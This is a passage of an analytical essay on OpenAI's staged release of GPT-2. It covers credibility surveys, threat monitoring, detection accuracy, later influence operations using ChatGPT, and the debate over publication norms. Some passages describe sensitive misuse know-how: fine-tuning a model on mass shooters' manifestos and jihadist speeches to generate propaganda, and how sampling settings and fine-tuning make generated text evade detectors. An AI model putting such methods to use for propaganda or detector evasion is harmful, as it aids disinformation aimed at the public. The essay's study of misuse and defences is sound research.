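OpenAI worked out part of this design as it went along. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) dates the term "staged release" to May, when the laboratory switched from withholding the full model to releasing it in increments. In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change its mind. It did not specify how much misuse, or how convincing a text, would stop the release, so the decision was left largely to its judgment once the results came in.

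OpenAI gave four outside institutions early access, either to the larger models or to a secure service that produced text from them. Cornell University studied whether people believed the output. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the generated text after someone had retrained the model. The November report contains results only from Cornell and Middlebury.

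The agreements allowed a partner to use the model only for approved research, barred it from passing the model on, and required a progress report every four weeks. Partners also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers, who are among Solaiman's co-authors, had access that nobody else had, but they were collaborators rather than independent judges of OpenAI's decision.

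### Watching for attackers

OpenAI's staff sorted potential attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill or money, who might be motivated by ideology or curiosity. The middle tier could program moderately well and might build a product such as a tool for posting spam. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", well-funded and highly skilled groups with long-term aims, many of them working for governments.

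Staff tracked the lower two tiers by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found discussion of misusing GPT-2, but it had died down by mid-May. The participants seemed to know little about machine learning, and staff thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion. This is a small example of Bostrom's attention hazard, in which a warning draws people to the danger. Staff later found some interest in using the model for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing it.

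Programmers had meanwhile built and openly shared tools that let GPT-2 post on Reddit and the chat service Discord. Malicious groups used both sites to organise, so the potential for abuse was obvious. Solaiman and colleagues still judged the immediate risk from these tools to be minimal, because turning them into a complete malicious product was slow. Getting consistently convincing messages from the model without a person checking them was also hard.

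The top tier of potential misusers was the most likely to have both the means and the motive, but OpenAI could hardly observe it. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it left governments and specialist companies to track such groups. Its finding that misuse was rare therefore applies only to amateurs and moderately skilled programmers who discuss their plans in public.

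### Did readers believe the text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran two kinds of survey. In the earlier kind, GPT-2 was given the opening of a real New York Times article to continue, and a person picked the most readable results from each batch. This imitates a propagandist who uses the model as an assistant and discards its failures. In one group of readers, 72% judged the machine-written articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. Solaiman and colleagues later reported that samples picked this way scored about 66% for the 355-million-parameter model and about 75% for the two larger models, whose scores were statistically similar to those of real articles.

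The follow-up survey did not use a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, read one story each. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4, and the researchers rescaled the sum of the three ratings to run from 1 to 10.

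The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. The smallest model scored significantly lower than the other two. The gap between the two largest was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. The full model's advantage was mainly in its best stories. 19 readers out of 200 gave its stories perfect marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million model.

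Many readers complained that they could not follow the story's logic, and one noticed that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but no one said in the written comments that a machine had written it. Readers who spotted errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. Accuracy varied more between the models than clarity or believability did, but it mattered less to readers, which helps explain why the scores were so close.

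OpenAI treated the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one, since it would add little to what was already public. This is a reasonable argument about the last step. But the survey report is dated October, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter model, which brought the larger jump in credibility. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about many small additions applies to model sizes as well as to papers.

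The survey also had narrower limitations. Every story came from the same opening sentence, and readers who think North Korea is unpredictable may find almost any story about it credible. The researchers tested the models one after another, so differences between groups of readers could explain part of the gap. They asked readers whether a story was credible, but did not measure whether it changed their opinions or whether they would have shared it.

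### Imitating extremists

Middlebury's researchers asked whether an extremist group could make GPT-2 write its propaganda. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small collection of texts so that it picks up their style and subject matter. They made four collections:

- **White supremacism:** the manifestos of five men who had committed or attempted mass shootings.
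- **Jihadist Islamism:** translated speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State.
- **Anarchism:** works including 22 issues of the magazine *Green Anarchy*.
- **Marxism-Leninism:** works by Lenin and Mao, among others.

They then gave each retrained model the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and fed the last sentence of each answer back in three times to get a longer text. They collected about 50 texts from each model. Each model used the vocabulary of its sources, and software that sorted the texts by topic separated them fairly cleanly by ideology.

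The models made mistakes. The white supremacist model, for example, produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one manifesto had quoted such arguments to refute them. A recruiter would have to discard that passage, but an occasional contradiction may not matter to a group that only wants to flood the comments under a video.

The experiment shows that someone with a few manifestos and some technical skill could have made such a generator in 2019. The researchers did not test whether the texts would persuade anyone. They also did not compare the effort of making the generator with that of copying and lightly editing existing manifestos, which extremists can already do.

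### Could software recognise it?

Much of the argument that releasing a language model helps defenders depends on being able to detect the text it generates, and OpenAI and others spent part of the nine months measuring how well detection works. In the tests below, about half the texts were genuine, so guessing would score 50%. The exception is Grover, the fake-news model built by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, for which Solaiman and colleagues reported only the result, not the mix of texts.

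| Detector | Text to recognise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier based on single words and word pairs | 124-million GPT-2 | 88% |
| The same classifier | Full GPT-2 | 74% |
| The same classifier | Full GPT-2, choosing only among the 40 likeliest next words | 93% |
| Full GPT-2, with no training as a detector | GPT-2, choosing only among the 40 likeliest next words | 83–85% |
| RoBERTa, a language model built for analysing text, trained as a detector | Full GPT-2 | About 95% |
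| Grover's largest version | Grover models' own articles | 92% |

Text from larger models was harder to detect, and detection also depended heavily on how the model chose its words. If GPT-2 always picks from a short list of likely words, its prose is unusually predictable and easy to recognise. Letting it choose more freely makes the text harder for a detector to distinguish from human writing. A detector trained on text produced with one method of choosing words could do no better than chance on text produced with another, though training on a mixture helped. Short texts were also harder to detect, and accuracy reached about 90% at around 70 words.

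An attacker can also fine-tune the model, which can make its output harder to detect. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, an existing detector's accuracy dropped to 76%. When Middlebury tried Grover's public detector on its extremist texts, the detector missed nearly all of them.

Even 95% accuracy is much too low for a detector used alone. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 1% are synthetic, and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine ones, so only about 16% of the 59,000 flagged posts are synthetic.

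| Accuracy on both kinds of post | Synthetic posts caught | Genuine posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The table shows why, since at 95% a moderator who deleted everything the detector flagged would remove about five genuine posts for every synthetic one.

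A weak detector can still be useful against a group of accounts. Grover's detector missed most of Middlebury's synthetic texts, but it almost never flagged human writing. As a hypothetical example, a detector might catch 2% of synthetic posts and wrongly flag one genuine post in 10,000. Out of 1,000 posts from a suspicious network, it would flag about 20 if a machine had written them, and probably none if people had. Investigators could then check other evidence, such as how quickly the accounts post or how many share an internet address. Platforms already used such signals against human propagandists, and Solaiman and colleagues expected them to stay useful even if synthetic text became indistinguishable from human writing.

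Grover's developers argued that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself, which would be a strong reason to publish it. But OpenAI found that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. If so, defenders mainly need many samples of a model's writing, which a developer can supply without releasing the model. OpenAI had published such samples in May, while it still withheld the two larger models. Outsiders would still need the weights to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and then train a detector on the results.

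### What the nine months could show

OpenAI released the full model in November and wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". There are at least three possible explanations. The delay may have kept the model from people who would have abused it. The model may have been too unreliable to be worth abusing. Or somebody may have abused it without OpenAI finding out.

A proper test of the staged release would have compared how often people misused GPT-2 with how often they misused a similar model released all at once, but OpenAI had no such comparison. It also didn't control access to the technology it was withholding. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Hugging Face and Grover's developers held back some of their models, and a student in Munich decided not to publish his copy,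 but in August a group from Brown University put a similar model online.

For at least the last two months of the delay, anyone with the skill to use the full GPT-2 could have downloaded something close to it, yet OpenAI still saw no misuse. Withholding the full model is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of observed misuse, at least during that period. The best guess is that GPT-2 was not useful enough to the attackers OpenAI could observe, although OpenAI learned this only by waiting and looking.

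By November, OpenAI accepted that secrecy would no longer work, because it had already described the model and capable people could rebuild it. Others had also released larger models by then. OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Clark had given this reason to MIT Technology Review in August, saying that if the field ever builds far more powerful systems, it will need past cases to learn from, and someone has to create them.

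The staged release worked better as practice for later releases than as a security measure. It produced a template contract, a set of detection results and a record of what was difficult. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, similarly thought at the time that staging had achieved little for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

Solaiman and colleagues ended with three recommendations for AI developers. The first was to build frameworks for weighing the harms and benefits of a release, because they had found these hard to weigh before a release. Work on this was under way with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the large AI companies.

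They also recommended shared arrangements that let outsiders study a model's risks before its release. Negotiating a separate contract with every partner took too long, so they suggested vetting researchers once and giving them access to several models. They acknowledged that each additional partner makes a leak more likely, and that private sharing can put researchers who lack money or connections further behind.

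Their last recommendation was for laboratories to talk to each other about unpublished work. Before February, OpenAI did not know whether others were about to release something similar, and even afterwards it could seldom find out how far the replications had got. Its decision depended on what other laboratories decided, so it was partly guessing. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose the policy one would want for the whole field runs into the same problem, since laboratories cannot easily follow a common policy without knowing about each other's work.

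### Clark's second thoughts

By 2024 Clark worked at Anthropic, and he concluded that the 2019 forecasts had been right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about the timing. Everything on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out years later. The consequences had so far been milder than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models was probably the mass production of low-grade web pages to earn money, which OpenAI had not listed.

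Clark traced part of the error to the attacker he and his colleagues had imagined. They had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, but very few organisations have that much skill, even among intelligence agencies. Misuse spread when the tools became easy enough for ordinary people to use. OpenAI's 2019 report had predicted that a simple interface would let unskilled people misuse such models, but not when this would happen. Clark also regretted making claims without experiments behind them. Nobody had tested the warning about impersonation, for example, although surveys had tested machine-written news.

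He suspected that the slow release had backfired, because people copied GPT-2 partly to prove OpenAI wrong, and that immediate publication would have led to fewer copies. This is plausible, but it is one participant's guess about what would have happened, and some groups were building similar models for their own reasons.

His figures on cost are a stronger argument against relying on delay. He cited an estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculated that the same training would cost about $250 five years later. If that 200-fold fall was steady, the price halved roughly every eight months, so the cost of making a copy would have dropped by more than half during the staged release. Withholding a model of that size can delay copies by months, perhaps a year or two, but it cannot keep the capability scarce.

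Clark still supported the February announcement's call for governments to track what AI systems can do and how they affect society, and he had promoted the idea in the years since. But he had become wary of strict policies based on confident predictions about when a danger will arrive.

### AI in influence operations since then

By 2024, OpenAI was finding and banning groups that used its models for influence operations, which are campaigns to sway public opinion by organisers who hide who they are. Ben Nimmo, who investigated these groups for the company, told KQED that all of them mixed AI-generated material with human work. AI helped them write more and translate better, but it did not solve their main problem, which was reaching people in a believable way.

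In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* covered the two most serious operations that the company has described, one from Russia and one from Iran. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reported that OpenAI rated them 5 and 4 on a six-point severity scale and had never before reported campaigns it considered high-impact.

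The Iranian group invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, about a dozen outlets, including one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but few people saw, liked or answered them.

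The Russian group ran a fake research institute in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what the institute published was their genuine research. The operators had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials had to respond. Even so, the group used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to its superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

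Both operations involved misuses that OpenAI had listed in 2019, including misleading articles, false identities and faked posts. But the automated comments, which came closest to the mass-produced text that people had feared from GPT-2, seem to have achieved the least. The greater successes depended on an editor accepting an article or on a convincing institute with real staff. OpenAI said the two operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, except that AI had made some of the work easier. The Cornell surveys had measured whether people would believe a text they were shown, but reaching readers turned out to be harder for propagandists than convincing them.

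Other cases from 2026 are similar. In August OpenAI described a Russian campaign that combined AI-generated posts with a website of copied and misattributed academic work, and judged that the campaign had reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a network from China that had secretly joined the American debate over building data centres. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among the misuse of Claude models that Anthropic had stopped since December 2025.

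Most of this evidence comes from companies describing the misuse of their own products. They choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, so the cases cannot show how common such operations are. Operations by domestic political groups may also be missing. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, an April 2026 article in Model Republic, a site critical of the AI industry's lobbying, alleges that an American news site used invented reporters and AI-written articles to attack the industry's critics. The allegation came to light because a man at an advocacy group received a strange interview request and passed it on.

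The companies also see only what people do on their own services. OpenAI could read the Russian and Iranian operators' requests and close their accounts because the operators used ChatGPT, even though they had hidden their location to get access. In 2019 it had to search public forums for hints of how people were using GPT-2, because anyone who had downloaded the model could run it in private. A group that writes propaganda with an open-weight model today is just as hard to observe, so the operations OpenAI has caught may not be typical of those it has missed.

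## How far did the Oxford work shape the GPT-2 dispute?

Oxford influenced the decision to withhold GPT-2 mainly through *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 report that Miles Brundage led from the Future of Humanity Institute. Three of its authors also signed OpenAI's announcement of the model. Bostrom's analysis of openness resembles parts of OpenAI's policy, but there is no direct evidence that it changed what the lab published. Shevlane and Dafoe's paper came too late to affect the decision.

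### OpenAI's doubts before GPT-2

OpenAI's founders privately doubted openness within a month of announcing the laboratory. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, emailed Musk, Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it acceptable not to share the science. For the time being he favoured sharing everything because it helped with recruitment, the same commercial motive Bostrom saw behind other companies' openness. Musk sent a one-word reply agreeing, and OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after he sued it.

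The email does not mention Bostrom, and his report on openness is very unlikely to have prompted it, since the report came out in 2016 and the email was written on 2 January that year. Sutskever was responding to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that somebody had sent to Musk. The worry was that AI might improve very suddenly and that a safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had discussed both possibilities at length, and Musk and Altman had each recommended it publicly. Bostrom therefore probably influenced how the founders thought about the danger, but that doesn't show that his later work on openness influenced what they published.

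In April 2018, OpenAI published a milder version of Sutskever's view in its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", but to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), quotes this passage and presents the decision to withhold the full model as a possible early example of reduced publishing.

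The Charter resembles Bostrom's views on two points. Like him, OpenAI was more willing to share safety research than technical work. It also worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions. If a careful project was about to finish first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and help it. That promise would be a sensible response to the close race Bostrom described. But the Charter doesn't mention him or cite any sources, and other people were worried about races by 2018. According to Shevlane, OpenAI was then the only prominent laboratory to say publicly that it expected to publish less.

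### The *Malicious Use* report

Brundage and his co-authors were concerned with people who use AI to undermine the security of individuals, groups or whole societies. This danger differs from that of an AI system escaping its designers' control because a person intends the harm. The idea did not begin with them. The earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane found was in a 2016 Quora answer by Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at OpenAI, who thought that talk of superintelligence had distracted people from this danger.

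The report made four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
- AI researchers should take seriously that their work is "dual-use", meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful applications. They should let this affect what they study and which norms they adopt, and warn the relevant people about harms they can foresee.
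- The field should find out how areas with more experience of dual-use research, such as computer security, handle it, and import their practices where they fit.
- A wider range of experts and affected groups should join the discussion.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted that other researchers reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks and that papers often come with code, so limiting the spread of a technique would probably be difficult even if it were desirable. It still called for research on other ways of sharing, such as assessing risks before publication or giving people access through a central service. It also raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons, but left it open.

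A year later, OpenAI tried out an answer by limiting the release of GPT-2. It listed the harms it could foresee and called the limited release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security. It also pointed to the long debates over publication in biotechnology and cybersecurity. These steps closely follow the second and third recommendations.

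The two documents also shared authors. Brundage moved from Oxford to OpenAI's policy team in 2018. He, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei had all worked on the report, and were three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement. The announcement also thanks eleven people for comments on drafts, including two more of the report's authors, Allan Dafoe and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. Crootof later argued publicly for new norms in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), a commentary carried by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Peter Eckersley, another of the report's authors and by then research director of the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment".

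At least one outsider pointed out the connection the day after the announcement. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that a fair response to OpenAI had to engage with what its researchers had already published. He considered the 2018 report the most thorough analysis of the subject and said that its lead author had been "heavily involved" in the decision.

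Shevlane's interviews with OpenAI staff support this. One of the report's authors, by then at OpenAI, told him that "talk is cheap" about publication norms and that acting on them is harder. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that withholding the model was partly symbolic, and that staff wanted to see what would happen if a lab departed from the usual practice, so that the field would be ready in five years, when it might matter much more.

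But Cameron also described causes that had little to do with any report. During 2018, people at OpenAI experimented with early versions of GPT-2, and some of the results alarmed them. Cameron remembered colleagues saying that OpenAI should not release the model before the American elections that November. Around the new year, Cameron realised how good the model had become while using it to write fake news about Brexit. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related system and listed the generation of "realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the normal way and wanted to raise the dangers first.

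These are recollections, and people who have made a controversial decision have reason to remember it as carefully considered. Still, the account is plausible because it includes accident and rivalry among the causes, as well as principle. Staff who had recently written a long report about misuse were probably quicker to see fake Brexit stories as a problem for publication, but they might have worried about them anyway.

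OpenAI's reference lists provide little evidence either way. The text of the announcement does not mention Bostrom or the 2018 report, and neither is among the 82 references in the final GPT-2 report by Solaiman and colleagues. The GPT-2 report cites a 2019 paper on how to release risky research by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone, neither of whom worked at Oxford. But Brundage and Clark helped write both the 2018 report and the GPT-2 report, so they knew the earlier one. Bostrom's openness paper has no comparable link to the GPT-2 report.

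Shevlane and Dafoe posted their paper in December 2019, a month after OpenAI had released the full model, so it could not have caused the decision. But Dafoe had commented on OpenAI's draft announcement, and he and Shevlane thanked Brundage and Clark, along with Rosie Campbell of the Partnership on AI, for comments on their paper. The two groups were in regular contact and probably took ideas from each other.

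### Was there anything new to withhold?

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Zachary Lipton, of Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in a blog post that withholding the model made sense only if OpenAI had something other laboratories lacked, but the work looked to him like ordinary mainstream research. Another researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous record on one test by 0.8.

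That test measures perplexity, which is roughly how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.5 and the previous best model 18.3. But on LAMBADA, where a model must follow a long passage to predict its last word, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the previous record was 99. Humans score about 1 or 2. The joke was fair about the Wikipedia test but left out LAMBADA, which mattered more for writing a coherent fake article.

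The critics were right that the method was not new, since OpenAI had mostly made an existing kind of model bigger. Howard thought this criticism missed the point, because the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that it can be done. He had been warning about the misuse of language models for some time, but few people outside the field had paid attention until they saw GPT-2's samples.

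Some of the anger was about credit. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly call its own model dangerously capable without seeming to claim a breakthrough. University researchers already thought companies got too much attention for their papers, and now journalists had tried GPT-2 before they had. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether withholding the model was right, but thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up.

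### Would openness protect the public?

Two Stanford students took opposite sides in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Zhang argued that knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs and be believed because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Zhang expected readers to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way.

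He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's best-known sample, a story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals have one distinctive horn in one sentence and four in the next. He thought secrecy had drawbacks too, since open code lets researchers build on each other's work quickly and check extraordinary claims. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

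Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that an attacker might not need a long or consistent story. He was more worried about "astroturfing", in which a company or government fakes public support. Someone had done this during an American consultation on internet regulation, but the fake comments were recognizable because they used almost the same wording. A model like GPT-2 could write thousands of short comments that all looked different.

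Zelikman thought Zhang had underestimated the harm scepticism would do. People rely on written language far more than on photographs. If they could no longer tell whether a person had written a comment, websites might have to verify everybody's identity, or users might talk only to people they already trusted. Knowing that text can be faked helps a reader doubt one suspicious article, but it helps much less against a forum full of plausible fake commenters. Zhang would presumably reply that these commenters would appear anyway, and Zelikman agreed that copies of GPT-2 would probably appear within months. He wanted to use that time to pass laws and to practise on a model whose release would not be catastrophic.

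The people who built similar models made a different case for openness, arguing that researchers needed such models to develop defences. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, told Shevlane that withholding them was the biggest danger, because defenders would then have no defence when an adversary built a better one. His team published Grover's training code, and he sent the largest model to researchers who emailed him, after looking them up on Google. Shevlane asked why this would make the world safer when handing out 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would not. Zellers agreed that he wouldn't give everyone a machine gun, but said that if every other person already had one, researchers would need to study them.

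This argument's weak point is its assumption that studying a weapon reveals a defence. Zellers did get a detector from Grover, but somebody still had to run it on what people wrote online. Another researcher told Shevlane that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have led to a good defence against nuclear weapons.

Richard Socher, the chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, continued to favour publication but changed his reasons. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that he first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models were not dangerous. In September 2019 his team released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. A user could, for example, ask for text in the style of a conspiracy forum. Socher now accepted that such models carried risks, but he saw those risks as a reason to publish because defenders needed the tools too.

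The Salesforce team said it had sought outside review from the Partnership on AI instead of relying on its own judgment. Shevlane found that the review was mostly a list of questions, which Salesforce answered privately. The Partnership's staff did not recommend releasing the model, and Salesforce refused to let Shevlane see the answers.

### Did both sides borrow from computer security?

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the discussion had "heavily borrowed concepts and conclusions" from the way computer security experts disclose software flaws. Only some participants did so explicitly.

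| Participant | Position on GPT-2 | Main argument or comparison | From computer security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Withhold the larger models at first | Responsible disclosure; also biotechnology | Yes |
| Howard | Undecided | Sudden release is like a zero-day attack | Yes |
| Zellers | Give researchers access | Attackers will build their own, and defenders must study the attack | Yes |
| Socher | Release | Security researchers need access to dangerous tools | Yes |
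| Aaron Gokaslan, who copied GPT-2 | Release | Delays for software flaws often last about a month | Yes |
| Lipton | Critical of withholding | The model is ordinary research | No |
| Zhang | Release | Photoshop, contrasted with nuclear weapons | No |
| Zelikman | Withhold | Astroturfing, and the limits of the Photoshop comparison | No |

The claim fits OpenAI and the teams that released their own models, and Shevlane and Dafoe said that those teams relied on the comparison most. But it doesn't fit the two essays in The Gradient, which contain some of the most developed arguments on either side. Nuclear weapons also came up repeatedly in Shevlane's later interviews. One student cited them to argue that nobody can hold technology back, and another researcher cited them to argue against spreading it.

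People who borrowed from computer security often took only the part that suited them. Responsible disclosure gives a program's maker time to repair a flaw, but nobody could repair the public's trust in text, and in February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. Gokaslan's objection to the length of the delay has the reverse problem. A programmer can sometimes write a patch in a month, but we can't infer from that how long people need to prepare for machine-written propaganda.

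The 2018 report had encouraged this borrowing by naming computer security as a model, although only "where applicable". Dafoe co-wrote it, but less than two years later he and Shevlane warned AI researchers that the comparison might not apply, because many misuses of AI have no easy patch.

### The people who copied GPT-2

OpenAI's plan depended on other capable groups holding back too. Howard estimated that an outsider could train a similar model in a month on 80 rented graphics chips for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with mistakes. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight chips and do it for about $20,000. A foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford either, while many of the small organisations that might help to resist it could not. He thought withholding the model gave people at least a couple of months to prepare but left those organisations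 without it, and he did not know which mattered more.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, the student in Munich, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it. He distrusted authority, thought OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and told Shevlane that the company's warnings had made the project more attractive: "It was much cooler to do something scary". He did not yet know that his copy was much worse than the original.

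Clark called Leahy and explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had done in public, including how Russia had used social media during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy grew more worried but still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studied how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris told him that releasing this particular model would probably do little harm. The important thing, he said, was for AI researchers to learn to give each other time when someone was unsure about safety, because one day a laboratory might need that time for a far more dangerous system. Leahy changed his mind immediately and kept his copy private.

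The argument for withholding models as practice is the closest the dispute came to Bostrom's argument about races. It came from Berkeley rather than Oxford, and it persuaded Leahy when the list of misuses had not. Because it does not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, it is hard to refute, but it is also hard to limit, since it could justify withholding almost anything.

Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the graduate students at Brown University, did publish their copy in August. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access, and they also wanted to show how easily an attacker could copy it. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. The two students emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice but got no reply, and they did not discuss the release with OpenAI's policy team.

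Zellers had also started work on Grover partly because of OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration version of one of the smaller withheld models, and they could not run the experiments they wanted on it, so they designed and trained Grover in about two months. OpenAI's caution therefore helped produce some of the models that weakened it. Neither the 2018 report nor the announcement seems to have anticipated this effect.

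Google also gave Leahy computing time worth about $43,000 and the Brown students about $500,000, although Gokaslan said that they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could have managed with less than $10,000. The Grover and CTRL teams used Google's cloud service too. Gokaslan thought Google wanted to show that its own chips were the easiest way to train large models, and he said its staff had asked for the Brown release to be quiet. Google's rival Nvidia then published code for training even larger models on its own chips. Both companies undermined OpenAI's publication norms, whether or not they had any opinion about such norms.

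Several other companies also held models back, for various reasons. An employee of Hugging Face, which shares AI models and software, told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to release a large copy of GPT-2 before OpenAI did, after borrowing so much from it. The Israeli company AI21 said that people were overstating the risk of fake news but that it respected its colleagues' judgment. According to Cameron, Nvidia kept its weights private to avoid bad publicity. Google, Microsoft and Facebook, the three largest corporate laboratories, quietly kept various models private because of the risks. Microsoft, for example, did not share the weights of a language model more than ten times the size of GPT-2. Cameron attributed this to concern about machine-written text. Some companies that did not share OpenAI's worries still delayed releases because OpenAI had made it embarrassing to seem careless.

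### How much of this was Oxford's influence?

The 2018 report is the most likely to have influenced the decision. Its authors helped make the decision, at least one of them saw GPT-2 as a chance to act on the report's ideas, and OpenAI handled the release much as the report had suggested. But Clark and Amodei already worked at OpenAI when they helped write it, so OpenAI was partly following its own staff's advice. Oxford provided the workshop, the lead author and much of the work that turned a general worry into a question about publication.

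Without the report, OpenAI would probably still have hesitated to release GPT-2, because the samples alarmed people who were just playing with the model, and OpenAI had already said in its Charter that it expected to keep some research private. But it would have been less likely to present its hesitation as an experiment for the whole field, which is what started the dispute.

Bostrom probably influenced the dispute, but indirectly. His book helped make OpenAI's founders and people like Shlegeris take advanced AI seriously, and the Charter expresses the same fear of a race. His paper on openness may also have had an influence, but the case for that rests on resemblance and on the small number of people involved. And OpenAI justified withholding GPT-2 by citing the danger of misuse, which was not his main concern. An internal discussion of his paper from those years would be much better evidence,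 and Musk's lawsuit has already made other emails from the period public.

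## Which AI papers and results should be held back, and who decides?

AI researchers have no agreed rule for which results to hold back. Some conferences ask authors to consider possible harm, and some companies review papers before publication, but the laboratory that makes a discovery usually decides what to do with it. In 2026 Anthropic published an attack on a security scheme nobody was using yet. Anthropic and OpenAI later withheld the details of weaknesses in systems people rely on every day. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports both decisions fairly well, but it is less helpful on who should have made them.

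### Why researchers disagree

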